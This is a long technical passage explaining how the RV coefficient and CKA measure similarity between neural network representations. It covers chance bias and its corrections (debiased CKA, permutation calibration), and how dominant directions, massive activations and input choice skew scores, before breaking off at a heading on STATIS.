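In *Resampling-Based Approaches to Study Variation in Morphological Modularity*, Fruciano, Franchini and Meyer (2013) showed that the coefficient depends on sample size in real shape data. They suggested comparing groups using small samples of equal size. This makes the comparison fairer, but every score still includes the null value. In *Evaluating modularity in morphometric data*, Adams (2016) simulated data with no modular structure and found that the coefficient changed with both the number of specimens and the number of variables. He concluded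 that comparing RV coefficients across data sets was uninformative and proposed the covariance ratio instead.

### Removing the diagonal

Most of the bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are never negative. Multiplying one network's diagonal entries by the other's adds a positive amount to the numerator even when the networks are unrelated. In the squares example, the entire numerator comes from the diagonal.

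In 2009 Smilde and colleagues proposed the modified RV coefficient, which sets both diagonals to zero and then takes the cosine as before. Josse and Holmes describe one of the Smilde team's tests, with 20 samples and 100 variables per block. As the correlation between the blocks increased from zero, the ordinary coefficient ranged only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the modified one ranged from 0 to 1.

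This removes most but not all of the bias. The rows of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries must be negative on average to balance the diagonal. This holds for both networks, which leaves a little spurious agreement. With many inputs the remaining bias is tiny, but for the two squares the modified coefficient still averages 0.33 over all shuffles.

Mayer, Lorent and Horgan, in *Exploratory analysis of multiple omics datasets using the adjusted RV coefficient*, took another route. When every variable has a variance of 1, the numerator of the RV coefficient is proportional to the sum of squared correlations between the variables of one block and those of the other. They replace each squared correlation r² with

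1 − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (1 − r²)

and make the same replacement in the denominator. Two unrelated variables have an average r² of 1/(n − 1), which this expression turns into zero. The adjusted RV coefficient is therefore unbiased for independent blocks. Mayer and colleagues also found that it often had a smaller average error than earlier versions, particularly with very many variables. However, the standardisation changes what the coefficient measures, because every unit now has the same variance, however strongly or weakly it originally varied.

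### Debiased CKA

Machine learning researchers usually use a correction based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the quantity in CKA's numerator. Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimate of it, and Kornblith and colleagues later put this estimate into all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the diagonal of each uncentred Gram matrix to zero.
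2. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row total divided by n − 2 and its column total divided by n − 2. Then add the total of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
3. Leave the diagonal at zero.
4. Take the cosine between the two resulting matrices.

The second step is a version of double centring that allows for the missing diagonal. It makes the off-diagonal entries sum to exactly zero, which removes the small negative bias in Smilde's version, so the average score over all shuffles is zero. Debiased CKA can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and unrelated networks will often score slightly below zero. The correction also works with nonlinear kernels, unlike Smilde's modified RV.

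When all inputs lie at the same distance from the centre, the calculation reduces to

debiased CKA = (RV − null value) / √((1 − βₓ/(n − 1)) × (1 − βᵧ/(n − 1)))

The numerator subtracts the null value, and the denominator rescales the result so that identical networks still score 1. The table shows how each correction affects the two squares.

| Measure | Observed score | Average over shuffles |
|---|---|---|
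| RV coefficient | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Modified RV (Smilde) | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted RV (Mayer) | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Debiased CKA | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Published "debiased" coefficients are not always comparable, because some authors restore the scale after subtracting the null value and others don't. Josse and Holmes only subtracted the null value, and reported 0.014 for a simulation with three linked variables. With unlimited samples, the coefficient in that simulation would be about 0.06. Dividing 0.014 by the denominator of the fraction, which is about 0.22 here, also gives about 0.06.

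Murphy and colleagues tested debiased CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA and the modified RV stayed near zero. In the brain data, debiased CKA gave zero for random and shuffled rows. For early visual areas, it gave a small positive score when the rows were correctly paired, and the score fell gradually as the researchers shuffled more of the images. The magnetic recordings showed no agreement.

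Large samples make the remaining error very small. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 when the pairs were shuffled.

Debiased CKA is still not strictly unbiased. Its three HSIC terms are unbiased if the inputs are independent draws, but the score divides one term by the square root of the product of the other two, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The formula does usually remove most of the error that comes from having few inputs.

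### When the units are also a sample

Measuring only some of the units causes a different bias. A brain recording may cover a thousand sites out of many millions of neurons, and someone comparing large models might keep a random subset of units to save memory. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA is too low in such cases.

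The denominator of CKA compares each network with itself. Debiased CKA leaves out the terms in which an input meets itself, but it keeps those in which a unit meets itself. Each such term compares a unit's activations with an exact copy, so it is larger than a typical comparison between two different units. The numerator has no such terms, because its units come from different networks. The denominator is therefore too large and the score too small. If the units have similar variances, the average result is roughly the true value divided by

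√((1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ) × (1 + (γᵦ − 1)/Qᵦ))

where Q is the number of units measured in each network and γ is the effective dimension that the full population of units would have. With 200 measured units and a γ of 300 in both networks, two perfectly matching populations would score only 0.40.

Chun and colleagues correct this by also leaving out the terms that pair a unit with itself. They tested the method on recordings from two monkeys viewing thousands of photographs. When they split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two groups, the true score between the groups should have been 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well below 1, by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimate was about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, and about 0.3 for IT, a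 later one.

They also point out that Murphy and colleagues misread the random-matrix test, taking the zero scores at every width as evidence that debiased CKA was no longer sensitive to the number of units. A correction that multiplies the true score by some factor gives zero whenever the true score is zero, whatever the factor, so the test can't show whether the number of units still affects the score when networks do agree.

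Whether to correct for sampled units depends on the question. A researcher comparing two complete layers has measured every unit, so debiased CKA is the natural choice. A researcher asking what a much wider layer of the same kind would look like needs Chun and colleagues' version, which corrects for sampled units.

Two studies interpreted almost the same experiment in opposite ways. Chun and colleagues passed random inputs through two sets of random linear weights and counted the result as perfect agreement, because two infinitely wide layers built this way would have the same Gram matrix. Gröger and colleagues treated any agreement as spurious, because the weights were unrelated. For two complete layers of finite width, the correct score lies between zero and perfect agreement, because random weights preserve some of the inputs' geometry, and wider layers preserve more of it. Some of the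 rise with width that Gröger and colleagues attribute to chance could therefore be real agreement. A score of zero is correct only if the inputs have far more dimensions than the layers have units.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no formula can completely remove the bias when the units are a sample. In the simple case used for the proof, every unit in the first network responds to inputs in the same way, called pattern 1. A randomly chosen unit in the second network follows pattern 1 with probability p and an unrelated pattern 2 otherwise. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). Any estimate can depend only on how many of the sampled units follow pattern 1, so its average is a polynomial in p. Because the true CKA is not a polynomial, the average can't equal it across a range of p.

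Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices instead. This distance is the sum of the terms comparing each network with itself, minus twice the term comparing the two networks. It involves no division, so it can be estimated without bias. However, it depends on the overall scale of the activations and has no fixed maximum, which makes it harder to interpret than a number between 0 and 1.

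Noisy measurements can also lower a score. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a caption as an incomplete observation of a scene. If each scene has several captions, you can estimate how much of the variation in a model's representations comes from the scene itself by comparing its representations of those captions. The method uses this amount in the denominator instead of the larger total variation, which raises the score. The corrected score estimates agreement about the scenes, which may be much higher than agreement about the captions the model processed.

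### Calibrating against shuffled rows

Permutation calibration doesn't need a special formula for each measure. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows many times, record the scores and use them to rescale the observed one. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the observed score, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this K times; they recommend at least 200.
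3. Put the observed score and the K shuffled scores in order. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.
5. Report the p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1).

In the earlier case of 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, the true value was 0.25 but the measured score was 0.85. The shuffled scores would cluster around 0.80, so the threshold would be close to 0.80. The calibrated score is then (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. A perfect match still scores 1.

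The procedure takes little compute for the RV coefficient because it computes the Gram matrices only once, and each shuffle just reorders the rows and columns of one of them. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. In their simulations with unrelated data, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, even when the noise contained many extreme values.

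The method also works for measures that have no debiased formula. One example is neighbour overlap, the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. For k neighbours and n inputs, its null value is k/(n − 1), regardless of layer width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01, so calibration barely changes the overlap score.

In simulations with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA at all the widths they tried. This is what one would expect for two layers of similar effective dimension, where both methods subtract nearly the same amount and restore the scale in nearly the same way. They can come apart in three situations:

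- **Few inputs.** Shuffled scores then vary widely, and the threshold is well above their average. Calibration turns weak but real agreement into zero, while debiased CKA may still give a positive number. With only four inputs calibration fails altogether, because a third of the shuffles of the two squares score 1 and the threshold is 1 as well.
- **Unequal effective dimensions.** Calibration uses one threshold for the pair, whereas debiased CKA corrects each network's self-comparison separately. In the simulation with three linked variables, rescaling with the null value in place of the threshold would give about 0.05, compared with a true value of about 0.06.
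- **Averages over many pairs.** Debiased scores for unrelated networks fall on both sides of zero and cancel out. Calibrated scores cannot be negative, so their average stays slightly above zero.

Debiased CKA is therefore better for estimating how much two networks agree, and the shuffles are better for testing whether they agree at all. Neither corrects the bias that comes from measuring only some of the units. Xiong and colleagues make this objection to calibration in general, which they say finds the right zero point but leaves this bias in place. A threshold for one pair of layers also doesn't account for a researcher picking the best of many pairs.

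### When shuffling rows gives the wrong answer

Shuffling is valid only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing of rows would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Groups of similar inputs break this condition.

Suppose a researcher takes 20 sentences from each of 50 documents, and each network gives nearly the same vector to all the sentences in a document. The data then have 1,000 rows but only about 50 independent observations. If both networks have an effective dimension of 10, two unrelated networks would score about 10/49, or 0.20. Shuffling individual sentences breaks up the documents and gives a null value of only 10/999, or 0.01, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the networks agree.

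Debiased CKA has the same weakness. Its formula excludes each sentence's comparison with itself but keeps the comparisons with its 19 near-copies, so it removes only about a twentieth of the bias. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* states that the HSIC estimate is unbiased when the scenes are independent samples.

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. Swapping whole documents tests whether the networks' representations have any structure in common, including which documents are alike. Shuffling sentences only within their documents tests whether the networks distinguish sentences from the same document in similar ways. A pair of networks might easily pass the first test and fail the second.

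Sequences need similar care because neighbouring tokens in a text, or frames in a video, tend to have similar activations. Thousands of rows may therefore contain far fewer independent observations. Keeping one row per text or clip avoids much of the problem. If more rows are kept, the shuffles should move long stretches of consecutive rows together.

### Why beating chance is a weak finding

A small p-value is evidence against the claim that two networks have no relationship at all, but hardly anyone believes that claim about trained networks that process the same inputs. If both networks respond to sentence length or image brightness, their representations are related, even if they have nothing else in common.

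With enough inputs, almost any relationship becomes statistically significant. For example, with 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.02 between two single units is significant at the usual 5% level, although the RV coefficient is only 0.0004.

When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, the significance test couldn't separate strong agreement from weak. All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with the 500 shuffles they used. The calibrated scores did differ between pairs and between measures, which matters for the debate about whether models are converging.

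A small sample creates the opposite problem. Josse and Holmes describe an experiment in which twelve tasters each arranged eight wines on a sheet of paper, then repeated the task a few days later. The RV coefficient between one taster's two arrangements was 0.36 (p = 0.16). For another taster, it was 0.49 (p = 0.04). The first taster may have been nearly as consistent as the second, but eight wines are too few to tell.

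## How do scaling, dominant directions and the choice of inputs change the coefficient?

Even after a correction for chance, the coefficient depends on how strongly each network represents each property of the inputs. The two squares from earlier show how large this effect can be. Networks X and Y share unit a, but only X has unit b and only Y has unit c. Their coefficient is 0.50.

If we triple unit a in both networks, so that its activations are 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the coefficient rises to 0.988. If we triple b and c instead, it falls to 0.012. As with the stretched rectangle, the linearly readable information is the same in all three cases.

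The coefficient changes so much because variances enter the formula squared. Tripling a unit multiplies its variance by nine, so a match between two tripled units counts 81 times as much. When a is tripled, both Gram matrices have eigenvalues 36 and 4, and the coefficient is 36²/(36² + 4²) = 0.988. When b and c are tripled instead, the matrices share only the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, and the coefficient is 4²/(36² + 4²) = 0.012.

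Debiasing doesn't help, because it corrects for chance but keeps the same weighting. Debiased CKA is 0.98 in the first case and −0.66 in the second.

Scaling units differently can give two copies of the same network a low coefficient. If a is tripled in one copy of X and b is tripled in another, the coefficient between the copies is only 0.22, and it approaches zero as the multiple grows. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, proves that slightly unequal scaling changes CKA only slightly. For example, enlarging one unit of X by 10% gives a coefficient of 0.996 with the original.

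Such rescaling can leave a real network's output unchanged. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones as they are. Tripling the weights into a ReLU unit and dividing the weights out of it by three does not change the network's function. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied function-preserving transformations to representations of CIFAR-10 images. The more uneven the stretching, the more it distorted the cosines between inputs and the more of their nearest neighbours it changed, so rescaling can also affect measures based on neighbours.

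### Standardising, whitening and removing components

Before computing the coefficient, researchers can change how much each direction counts. Standardising divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation. Whitening does the same for each principal direction. Researchers can also delete the directions with the most variance. The table shows each treatment applied to the squares.

| Version of X and Y | Untreated | Columns standardised | Whitened | Top component removed |
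|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tripled | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| b and c tripled | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a tripled, then both networks rotated by 45° | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0 |

Standardising works in the first two rows because each property has its own unit. In the last row, every unit is an equal mixture of a strong direction and a weak one, so all the units have the same variance and standardising doesn't change the score. The effect of standardising therefore depends on the axes, which the RV coefficient is meant to ignore. A network with property *a* tripled and a rotated copy of that network have a coefficient of 1 before standardising and 0.78 afterwards. Standardising also gives a nearly inactive unit, which may carry mostly noise, as much variance as any other.

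Whitening isn't affected by rotation, but it amplifies noise more systematically. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* found covariance eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening would stretch the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. *Geometric Stability* (2026) measured how stable the geometry within a single representation was, and whitening lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.50.

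Whitening also raises the null value, because it makes a layer's effective dimension equal to its number of units. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated whitened layers of 768 units would score 0.75 on average, and any two whitened layers of 1,023 units would score 1. CCA also involves whitening, and Gröger and colleagues report that its average score for unrelated layers is highest when the number of units is close to the number of inputs.

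With the top component removed, the coefficient measures how similar the networks are in their remaining directions. They are similar there if the shared unit is the weak one, but not if it is the strong one. However, removing the strongest direction may discard the most informative one. In the earlier example of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, the strongest direction separated animals from vehicles.

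The number of components removed also matters. When *Geometric Stability* removed the top 30 components from a representation, the debiased CKA between the remainder and the original was −0.08. The remainder still had a stability score of 0.28, so it contained more than noise, but it had almost no influence on CKA.

### Very large activations in transformers

Some language models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these vary much less between inputs than other activations, and act as fixed biases that the model needs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats that paper's definition, which requires the largest activation to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in a few fixed units and on only a few tokens, often including the first.

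Centring removes a constant only if every row of the representation matrix contains it. When each row is a token, only a few rows do. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that beyond a certain layer, the first token's vector is longer than those of other tokens and points in almost the same direction whatever the text. The first-token rows therefore form a small cluster far from the other rows.

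Suppose that in each of two networks, the vectors for the first token of every 512-token text cluster together and are 30 times as long as the others. The direction towards this cluster then has about 1.75 times as much variance as all other directions combined. If the vectors for the other 511 tokens were unrelated between the networks and had an effective dimension of 10 in each, the RV coefficient would still be about 0.97.

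Using only the last token of each text avoids this cluster, but averaging over tokens may not. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, and left out the first position to fix this. Centring would also help if the first token contributed equally to every row. However, its share of the average is larger in short texts than in long ones, so two networks could score highly merely because their rows both reflect text length.

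*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined how very active units affect CKA. It compared every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with every layer of Qwen3-4B, using tokens from 200 texts. The middle layers reached a CKA of 0.99, although the larger model was far better at mathematics. Different pairs of middle layers also had nearly the same score, so the scores were of little use for identifying which layers corresponded.

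The most active unit's average magnitude was 47 times the median unit's in the smaller model and 57 times in the larger one. If the units' standard deviations differ by the same factors, a match between the two most active units counts about seven million times as much as a match between two median units. Yang and colleagues removed the most active 1% of units from each model (20 of 2,048 and 25 of 2,560). The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, and the match between the last layers was only 0.38.

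Chance does not explain this kind of saturation. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) found very high CKA across the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M, using 16,000 tokens per layer. Only 12.5% of layers had their best match at the same depth, and debiasing did not change that figure. Replacing the smaller model with an untrained copy lowered the average score for layers at the same depth from 0.883 to 0.059. The paper concludes that the similarity is real, and the results do rule out chance. But the comparison with an untrained model doesn't show how many directions the two trained models share, because an untrained model would lack any dominant directions that training produces.

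This problem is worse in some language models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above about 40 in Llama-3-8B and one of the OLMo models. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance there, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds.

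A single direction that holds half the variance can largely determine the RV coefficient. Suppose two networks share a direction that holds 50% of the variance in each, and the other 50% is spread evenly over 100 directions that don't match at all. In each network, the shared direction contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of squared variance shares, and the other hundred together contribute 0.0025. The coefficient is therefore 0.25/0.2525, or about 0.99.

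The same can happen when researchers use CKA to track changes within one model. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) measured CKA between neighbouring layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Agreement between the layers' top three principal components followed almost the same pattern as CKA, with sharp drops at layers 4 and 12. The pattern disappeared when the study used the top ten components, so a sudden drop in CKA may reflect a change in only a few directions.

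Researchers deal with dominant directions in several ways. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five units could dominate cosine and Euclidean similarity in transformer language models, and recommended standardising the columns. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading principal components before comparing models with brain data. Removing units suits massive activations because they occur in a few fixed units. A dominant direction spread over many units would remain after a few were removed, so removing components is the safer test when the source of the variance is unknown.

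### Small groups of inputs that dominate

A few unusual inputs can also create a dominant direction. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied ResNets, a family of image classifiers. In very wide or deep ResNets, long runs of consecutive layers looked nearly identical under CKA. One interpretation was that these layers were redundant.

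Within each run, the first principal component explained most of the variance. When one component dominates, the RV coefficient is close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the test images along this component and found that most were close together, while a few were orders of magnitude farther out than the median. These outlying images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random starting point.

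When the researchers then left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block of similar layers disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, removing 1% was enough. They also replaced each image with a single colour, taken from its top-left pixel. Plain blue images strongly activated the network that responded to blue backgrounds but not the one that responded to white, and plain white images did the opposite.

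Dominant inputs raised the similarity between layers in the same network, because the same images dominated each layer, but lowered it between networks, because different images dominated each one. Dominant inputs can therefore make both high and low coefficients misleading.

The high similarity between these layers was not necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalized networks during training whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, which removed the blocks of similar layers without reducing accuracy. They caution that their work mainly concerns large networks trained on small datasets, so it doesn't show how often dominant images affect today's largest models.

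A similarity measure that uses only near neighbours gives distant groups less influence. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, reproduced the block pattern in a ResNet-50 using ordinary CKA. When they limited each image's similarities to its nearest neighbours, the pattern weakened in the later layers, and a stricter version of the method weakened it further. On the ReSi benchmark, the stricter version did best on vision tests, but CKA with an ordinary RBF kernel clearly did best on language tests.

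### Changing the score without changing the network's behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far moving some of the inputs can change the score. They took a representation, made a copy and moved a subset of the copy's points a long way in one direction. As the distance grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

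ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √β

where ρ is the share of points in one of the two groups (moved or unmoved), m is that group's average vector in the original, s is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and β is the effective dimension.

The formula implies that CKA is very sensitive to outliers. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 10, and a single input of typical length moves far away. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9,999, and CKA approaches about 0.0003. A reader could conclude from this value that the representations have almost nothing in common, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

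The displacement needn't affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement, that layer computes the same values as before. Davari and colleagues tested a similar case with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, using the last layer before a classifier's output. They fitted boundaries between the classes, then moved the representations of some images in a direction that did not cross those boundaries. CKA fell almost to zero, although the same boundaries still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

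Next, they trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its original outputs. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Its accuracy was 85.5% after training to make all its layers look alike, and 85.4% after training to make them look different. They also produced heatmaps of CKA scores in the shapes of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and the network's accuracy in these cases was between 85.3% and 85.7%.

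In the version where all the layers looked alike, the researchers found that the network had changed its scores by moving part of one class far away from the other images, a method nobody had specified. If two layers displace the same images, each layer's Gram matrix mainly reflects which images moved, so the coefficient approaches 1, but it falls if only one layer displaces them.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly found that training pairs of language models to have low CKA made their representations look different but left their outputs very similar. The CKA between their gradients, which indicate how each model's activations should change to improve its predictions, also stayed high. In image classifiers, however, the same training lowered the similarity of the gradients too.

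These experiments show that CKA can change a great deal without a noticeable change in behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary training often causes this. Davari and colleagues note that the transformations they studied may never occur in many applications. They advise more caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the details of the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise, such as whether the animal had to attend to colour or motion.

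For one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real brain data. The score at which the classifier did nearly as well as on the real data varied between datasets and similarity measures, and in one dataset it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. A single threshold for a "good" score would therefore be arbitrary.

The adjusted noise matched the strongest principal component first and the weaker ones much later. Cloos and colleagues explain this by calculating what happens when noise of the same variance replaces one component. If λₖ is that component's eigenvalue, CKA falls to approximately

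1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ²

If one component holds 90% of the variance and another holds 10%, losing the smaller one lowers CKA only to 0.988 but lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.90. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, the order and timing were almost the same. The result therefore comes mainly from the measure and the spread of variance, not from anything specific to brains.

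The experiment shows that a high CKA alone does not prove that a network holds the information needed for a task. Noise optimised for CKA is an artificial case, though, and a trained network might not reach the same score with such uninformative representations.

### Similarities already present in the inputs

Two networks can also score as similar because both preserve similarities that were present in the raw inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and one with no training. The networks' early layers had high CKA scores with one another, even though their filters looked very different.

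In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The CKA between the first layers of these networks was 0.99 on 20 images, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on another set of images. Images with similar pixels remained similar in the random networks, so the networks' Gram matrices were nearly the same.

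Their correction subtracts this common influence in four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, for example from pixel values.
2. For each network, find the multiple of this matrix that best fits the network's own Gram matrix, and subtract it.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the remainder so that it is a valid Gram matrix again, and restore its overall scale.
4. Compute CKA between the two results.

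In the squares example, suppose unit a copies the brightness of an image and only brightness varies in the raw inputs. The correction removes a from both networks and leaves b in one and c in the other, so the score falls from 0.50 to 0. For the ResNets, the corrected CKA was 0.43 between the random networks and 0.72 between the related ones, which reverses their original order.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test on the full CIFAR-10 test set, checking whether each of 50 pairs of trained networks scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did so with corrected CKA, but none did with ordinary CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either measure. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers of these trained networks really differed, because the two training sets contained different kinds of objects.

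The correction made the biggest difference when the inputs changed from one comparison to the next. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each version with the original using text in that language. They expected CKA to be lower for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA and a language's similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. In another test, the average correlation between CKA and models' accuracy at classifying distorted images barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.145.

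A CKA of 0.99 between random networks is accurate, because their first layers do arrange the 20 images in almost the same way. The correction instead measures whether two networks change the input geometry in similar ways. Cui and colleagues note that the correction is unlikely to affect the conclusions when all the networks process the same dataset, and that some neuroscience studies should keep the input similarities because they are part of what is being studied. The correction is harder to apply to text because words have no obvious equivalent of pixel values, so the researcher must choose how to measure input similarity.

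Obvious categories have a similar effect, even when the raw inputs don't reveal them. Suppose half the inputs are recipes and half are legal contracts, and both networks separate the two. If this distinction accounts for 30% of each network's variance, and the rest has an effective dimension of 20 and no relation between the networks, the coefficient is

0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²/20) = 0.79

Almost any two language models would separate recipes from contracts, so a collection containing both could give every pair of models a high RV coefficient. The similarity is real, but it reflects a distinction the researcher introduced by choosing the texts.

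The choice of inputs can also lower the score, for example when a single caption or photograph captures a scene incompletely. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* shows that the measured CKA is then the true agreement about the scenes multiplied by two reliability factors, one for the vision model and one for the language model. Both factors are 0.5 if, in each model, differences between captions or photographs of one scene produce as much variance as differences between scenes, in the same directions. A true value of 0.80 then appears as 0.20. Averaging five captions and five photographs per scene would raise each factor to 0.83 and the score to 0.56.

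### Checks that separate these effects

The first check needs no new data. In the eigenvector form of the RV coefficient, dividing the largest term in the numerator by the whole numerator gives the share of the score that comes from a single pair of directions, one in each network. If that share is 95%, the coefficient mostly compares those two directions. Repeating the comparison under different conditions can then show where they come from.

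| Repeat the comparison… | A large change suggests that… |
|---|---|
| with standardised columns | a few units with high variance drive the score |
| without the top components | a few directions drive it, possibly spread over many units |
| without the rows that have the longest vectors | a few inputs or tokens drive it |
| within one category | it mostly reflects differences between categories |
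| after subtracting the input similarities | the networks mainly preserve the geometry of the inputs |
| on a different kind of input | the result is specific to the first set |

An unchanged score can be misleading. Standardising did not change the score for the rotated squares, even though one direction accounted for nearly all of it. Restricting the comparison to one category leaves fewer inputs, which raises the null value, so ordinary CKA could stay high for that reason alone. Debiased CKA is better for this check.

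A fresh sample of the same kind of input can reveal whether a few accidental outliers produced the original score. It won't expose a problem that recurs in every sample, such as the outsized activation at the first token of each text. Inputs of a different kind can show whether the similarity between layers depends on the type of data. Nguyen and colleagues found that the blocks of similar layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 persisted with distorted CIFAR-10 images and with photographs of other objects, but medical images produced a very different pattern.

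## How is agreement among many models or layers put into one number?

Ten models with 12 layers each give 120 blocks and 7,140 pairs of blocks, too many coefficients to read one by one. The RV matrix arranges the coefficients in a square table, with one row and one column per block and ones on the diagonal. All the blocks must cover the same inputs. Any correction for chance must be applied to each entry before the table is summarized, because inflated entries inflate the summary.

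### Averages and eigenvalues

The simplest summary is the average of all the entries off the diagonal. Klingenberg (2009), in *Morphometric integration and modularity in configurations of landmarks*, introduced it as the multi-set RV coefficient. For k blocks it is

multi-set RV = Σ RV(i, j) / (k(k − 1)/2)

where the sum runs over every pair of different blocks, counted once.

Klingenberg, a biologist, studied whether parts of a fruit fly's wing vary together. In one analysis, Klingenberg divided the wing into three regions and measured how the left and right wings differed in each of 109 flies. The three pairs of regions had RV coefficients of 0.062, 0.044 and 0.062, and their average, the multi-set RV, was 0.056. To test it, Klingenberg shuffled the flies separately within each region and recomputed the average many times. The p-value was 0.0013, compared with 0.013 to 0.062 for the single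 pairs. Pooling can therefore reveal an association that is too weak to be clear in any one pair. But the null hypothesis is that no region is related to any other, so one related pair among many unrelated ones could be enough to reject it.

The second summary uses the eigenvalues of the RV matrix. They add up to k, because the diagonal contains k ones. The first-eigenvalue share is the largest eigenvalue divided by k. If every pair of blocks has the same coefficient r, the share is

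r + (1 − r)/k

The share is at least 1/k, or 50% for two blocks and 10% for ten, even when the blocks have nothing in common. A share of 60% corresponds to an RV of 0.20 between two blocks, but to an average RV of about 0.56 among ten equally similar blocks. Shares from studies with different numbers of blocks are therefore not comparable. Subtracting 1 from the largest eigenvalue and dividing by k − 1 removes this problem. The result equals the pairwise RV when all pairs have the same RV.

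Neither the multi-set RV nor the first-eigenvalue share shows whether the blocks fall into groups. Suppose ten models form two groups of five, with an RV of 1 within each group and 0 between them. The multi-set RV is 0.44 and the first-eigenvalue share is 50%. Ten models in which every pair has an RV of 0.44 give the same two numbers. The second eigenvalue distinguishes the two cases, since it also accounts for 50% of the total when there are two groups, but less than 6% when all pairs have the same RV.

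### STATIS, step by step

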